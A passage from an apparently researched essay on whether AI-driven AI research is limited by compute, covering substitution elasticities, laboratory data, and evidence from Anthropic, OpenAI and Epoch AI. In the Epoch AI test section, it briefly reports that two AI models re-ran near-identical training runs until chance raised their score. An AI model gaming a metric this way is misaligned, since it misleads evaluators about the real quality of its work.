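- If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

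Past data cannot tell these cases apart, because the number of human researchers rarely came near the ceiling.

A spending jump that multiplies compute by M multiplies research speed by M^λ below the ceiling, but adds nothing at the ceiling until the tools improve. A laboratory that has just replaced a thousand people with a million AI researchers may already be at the ceiling. If so, a government that gave it ten million AI researchers would mostly be paying for repeated work.

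The ceiling may be high. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching to AI researchers, which can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share code and results. Eth and Davidson likewise expect AI copies to get in each other's way less than people do. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so a million of them may explore fewer ideas than a million distinct researchers would. Trammell proposes giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time and seeing where the gains stop. This would also show how much research speeds up with extra compute.

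On the other hand, Ord points out that the model includes how many researchers the chips can run, but not whether those researchers become more intelligent. AI could work on both, so the model may give something like a lower bound on speed. Part of a spending jump could also go into training smarter AI researchers instead of running more copies, and the ceiling would not limit that in the same way.

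Finally, better algorithms may need more compute before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, only more compute raises capability. Ten times the compute would then make AI up to a hundred times as capable, because the extra compute also lets developers benefit from algorithms that researchers have already found.

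Their case rests on the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that past algorithms helped most at large scale. But laboratories may have found such algorithms because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for ones that help at smaller scales. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for those.

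## Can AI research speed up without more compute?

AI researchers would still need chips to test the algorithms they think of. If small tests are enough, a million AI researchers could make rapid progress on the hardware a laboratory already has, and takeoff might be over before a government's new data centres opened. If the tests have to be large, most of those researchers will be waiting for results, and the supply of compute will still limit the speed of research.

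### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more experiment compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

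With a constant elasticity and equal weights, research input is

$$I = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where L is research labour, human or AI, and X is experiment compute, each measured relative to its starting level. When σ is 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, √(LX). The table shows what happens to research input when AI multiplies labour by 100.

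| σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 100, experiment compute × 10 | Labour × 1,000, experiment compute × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (near-perfect substitutes) | 47 times | 53 times | 470 times |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 (strong complements) | 1.2 times | 12 times | 12 times |

In the last column, the laboratory gets ten times as many chips, so it can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments. Research input is ten times what it would have been without the extra chips, whatever the elasticity. Almost all of that gain comes from running more AI researchers if researchers and experiments are near-perfect substitutes, and from running more experiments if they are strong complements.

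The elasticity matters more for timing. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that labour rises 100-fold on the day of full automation and then stays there. Suppose also that a government orders ten times the chips that day, and that they start running two years later. The next table shows how long the laboratory takes to make what would have been ten years of software progress at its old pace.

| σ | Without extra chips | With extra chips after two years | Time saved |
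|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | none |
| 1 | 3.2 years | 2.4 years | 10 months |
| 0.2 | 9.2 years | 4.3 years | 4.9 years |

Better software would also let the laboratory run more AI researchers, which would shorten the times in the first two rows but hardly change the last. Late spending therefore saves the most time where AI researchers can make the least progress without that spending.

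When σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, the limit on research input depends heavily on the value of σ. With equal weights, unlimited labour can raise research input by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 if σ is 0.5, 5 if it is 0.7 and about 500 if it is 0.9. A laboratory would reach a limit of 2 almost at once but might never reach one of 500 during takeoff.

### An estimate from four laboratories

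Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If companies minimise their costs,

$$\ln\frac{X}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

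where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of a line fitted to the data is an estimate of σ.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories increased their compute per employee by proportionally more than the change in relative prices, as they would if compute and labor were good substitutes.

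The second version counts experiments instead of FLOP. A test that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger, so Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by the compute used in training. This measures how many experiments a company can run near the scale of the largest training runs. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

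The two versions give different results because they imply opposite price trends. If the price of a FLOP halves while the largest training run grows fivefold, compute gets cheaper but an experiment at that scale costs 2.5 times as much. Over the period, the price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them. This suggests that researchers could not easily do without these experiments.

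If σ is above 1, progress with a fixed stock of chips accelerates when the return to research is above 1, as in the feedback equations of the previous section. If σ equals 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), only labour's share of the return counts towards that threshold. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that AI researchers could keep progress accelerating only if a fixed number of human researchers could too, a condition Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

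*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the Cobb–Douglas case, with compute accounting for about two thirds of research input. This divides the effective return by three and puts it below 1. Davidson and Houlden start from a higher return and cut it somewhat less to account for fixed compute, from 4 to 1.7. These two differences largely explain why they conclude that progress could accelerate.

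### How far to trust the estimate

The most serious weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one data point, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it varied.

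The problem is worse for the second version, whose key input is the number of near-frontier experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, that number never changes in the data. With that ratio fixed, the estimate depends on how staff numbers moved with prices after controlling for training compute. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is partly automatic.

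The baseline estimate of 2.58 is sensitive to the choice of method and data. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but one way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate from above 1 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. In the example above, 100 times the labour would multiply research input by 35 at 2.58 and by 7 at 0.89. With data only from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1 as well.

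The remaining data are rough too. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. Wages, model sizes and chip performance rose together over the decade, which makes it hard to separate a response to prices from a general trend. The method also assumes that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price, which is doubtful when chips are scarce.

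Even a perfect estimate of the elasticity would describe companies with hundreds or thousands of human researchers. The elasticity could differ once a laboratory has a million AI researchers and has used up the easiest ways of saving compute.

### How large do experiments have to be?

The two versions differ in one assumption, which other evidence can test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the feedback loop probably fails without more compute if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must.

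*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Among those that used significant resources, the estimated compute needed doubled every year.

At Barnett's rate, the compute needed per experiment doubles each year, which is much slower than the fivefold yearly growth of frontier training runs. Over five years, doubling gives a factor of 32, while fivefold growth gives more than 3,000. If a laboratory triples its research compute every year, it can run 1.5 times as many experiments each year as the year before at Barnett's rate, but 40% fewer if experiments must grow as fast as the largest runs. The truth may therefore lie between Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

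With fixed chips, though, even a yearly doubling in the compute needed per experiment would halve the number of experiments each year. That doubling might not continue, since the largest runs would also stop growing. Barnett's list also covers only methods used in two publicly described models, and the leading companies' secret methods may have needed larger tests.

Some improvements, such as the algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues found to help mainly at large scale, may be impossible to find with small tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that only a few of these algorithms may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. A researcher with a small budget might test one of them, see no benefit and drop it.

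On the other hand, the same article suggests that better data may account for most software progress. Selecting or writing better data depends partly on judgement, so AI researchers might do much of it without large experiments. But someone still has to train a model to find out whether the data helped.

### Weak links

Economists who study automation often expect complementarity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks in which the least productive ones, the weak links, limit total output. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve rapidly. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, AI raises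 output by only 4% by 2040 in this model, and any growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

AI research has several possible weak links. Today they include the tasks that AI does badly. After full automation, they would be physical limits that adding AI researchers would not relieve, such as the supply of chips for experiments and the time a training run takes. Cunningham and colleagues separate the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for experiments and training, because a shortage of any one could weaken the feedback.

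Jones and Tonetti's evidence comes from sectors of the US economy, so it gives a reason to expect complementarity in AI research but doesn't measure it there. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a similar argument from Epoch AI, which said that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy but that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

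Strong complementarity would also limit the gains from adding compute, because the formula treats labour and compute alike. If σ were 0.5, a laboratory that kept the same staff could at most double its research input, however many chips it bought. Laboratories have greatly increased compute per employee, and most of that spending would have been wasted. Those who think compute is a bottleneck can reply that larger models needed larger experiments, so the number of useful experiments per employee rose much less. The disagreement is then again about how large experiments have to be.

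### Getting more from the same chips

AI researchers could save compute in several ways. The simplest is to run small experiments and extrapolate. In 2024, researchers developed the training method Muon on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or by 21%. Anyone can repeat a test that short many times a day, but a laboratory still has to check the most successful methods on larger models before relying on them.

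Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for extrapolation from small experiments to large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are reliable, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Their conclusion holds as long as that factor is constant, since every year benefits equally. It would change if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, because their labour would then increase the number of useful experiments the same chips can run.

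Choosing experiments well has a similar effect. If one in 20 of the ideas a lab tests works, and better judgement raises that to one in 5, the lab finds four times as many improvements with the same chips. This gain is limited, because a lab can't do better than testing only ideas that work.

AI can also make experiments run faster. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that rewrote chip-level code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, and made it over 15% better than the best human versions. Running and timing such code takes little compute, and the faster code frees up chips. Eth and Davidson think workarounds like these could allow progress to accelerate on fixed compute, though more slowly than if experiments were plentiful.

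Faster coding speeds up research only until something else becomes the bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied the same kind of formula to coding and other research work at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and other work were perfect complements and coding had taken half of researchers' time, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa infers an elasticity of at least 0.5 and calculates that coding agents made researchers about 2.8 times as productive. After adjusting for wordier code and other distortions, Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Anthropic also warns in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

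This elasticity is between two kinds of labour, so it leaves open how well labour replaces compute. For that, Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

$$\text{speed of research} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}$$

Under this formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes 3.5 times the productivity. Ten times the research compute would make research 2.8 times as fast, the same effect as making every researcher 6.6 times as productive. But the formula assumes an elasticity of 1, so it can't be used to test whether that value is right. Greenblatt is also sceptical of large gains in labour productivity, and in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* he calls a true fourfold speedup very unlikely.

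### How much did compute contribute at Anthropic?

The acceleration at Anthropic is the closest thing to a real case of AI labour speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal performance data, compute and staff figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates the pace has doubled, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

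METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is a separate input. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. For example, if labour and research compute rose by the same factor and together explain METR's 80%, labour would account for 55% of that, or 44% of the total.

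Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, without data on what it actually did. Anthropic's total compute did grow quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports nearly $10 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes serving customers, so it does not show how much went to experiments. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If Tadepalli is right, the Anthropic case is weaker evidence that labour can replace compute, and a government that paid for more experiments could have a large effect even while AI did much of the research.

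### What AI agents can do in 2026

OpenAI's data show the labour side improving fast. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

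These rates measure how much human work AI can replace. They don't measure how much research the extra work produces when the number of chips is fixed. For example, an agent that monitors a training run perfectly frees a person from doing it, but the run takes just as long.

Spending on agents is somewhat more informative. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI could have given those chips to experiments or customers, so it evidently considers AI labour at least as valuable a use of them at current quantities. But this doesn't show how its choice would change as AI labour gets cheaper, which is what an elasticity describes.

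Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Agents may have helped people design and launch more experiments, but the company had more compute too. Because both inputs rose at once, the increase is consistent with either a high or a low elasticity.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do a whole research project. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a method for improving a model after pre-training. It compared their results with a recent human invention, unknown to either model, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 produced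 no useful method.

Both models also used some of their available compute to repeat nearly identical training runs until chance gave a better score. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still did not match its results, which suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. On this task, the main limit on these models seems to have been research skill rather than compute.

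Epoch AI gave both models the same budget, so the test doesn't show how much ten times the GPU time would have helped. The budget was also small, worth only a few days of a median OpenAI researcher's AI use. Compute could become the main limit once AI has better judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the general point that some bottlenecks stay hidden until others are removed.

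### Evidence that could settle it

Data on how laboratories divide their chips could provide a better test. Most of the available figures cover a single period, such as OpenAI's even split between research and customers in 2025. These figures can help estimate how much weight to give compute in the formula, but one year's shares are consistent with any elasticity.

We could learn more from changes in the shares of research compute that go to AI researchers and to experiments. As AI labour gets cheaper, a company that finds it a good substitute for experiments will devote a growing share of its research compute to running AI researchers. If the two are complements, the share going to experiments will grow instead. The hundredfold rise in OpenAI's share for coding AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, may only reflect the arrival of a new tool rather than substitution, because the share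 started from almost nothing just as coding agents were becoming useful.

Several more years of such data would make the comparison more convincing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish three measures, including compute allocation, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

A laboratory could get an answer sooner by experiment. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. With AI agents, a company could vary both labour and compute. It could, for example, give the same research problem to 10 or 1,000 agents, with either 3,000 or 30,000 hours of GPU time. If the extra agents help little with the small budget but a lot with the large one, labour and compute are complements. The problems would have to include methods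 that work only at large scale, or the results would overstate how useful small experiments are.
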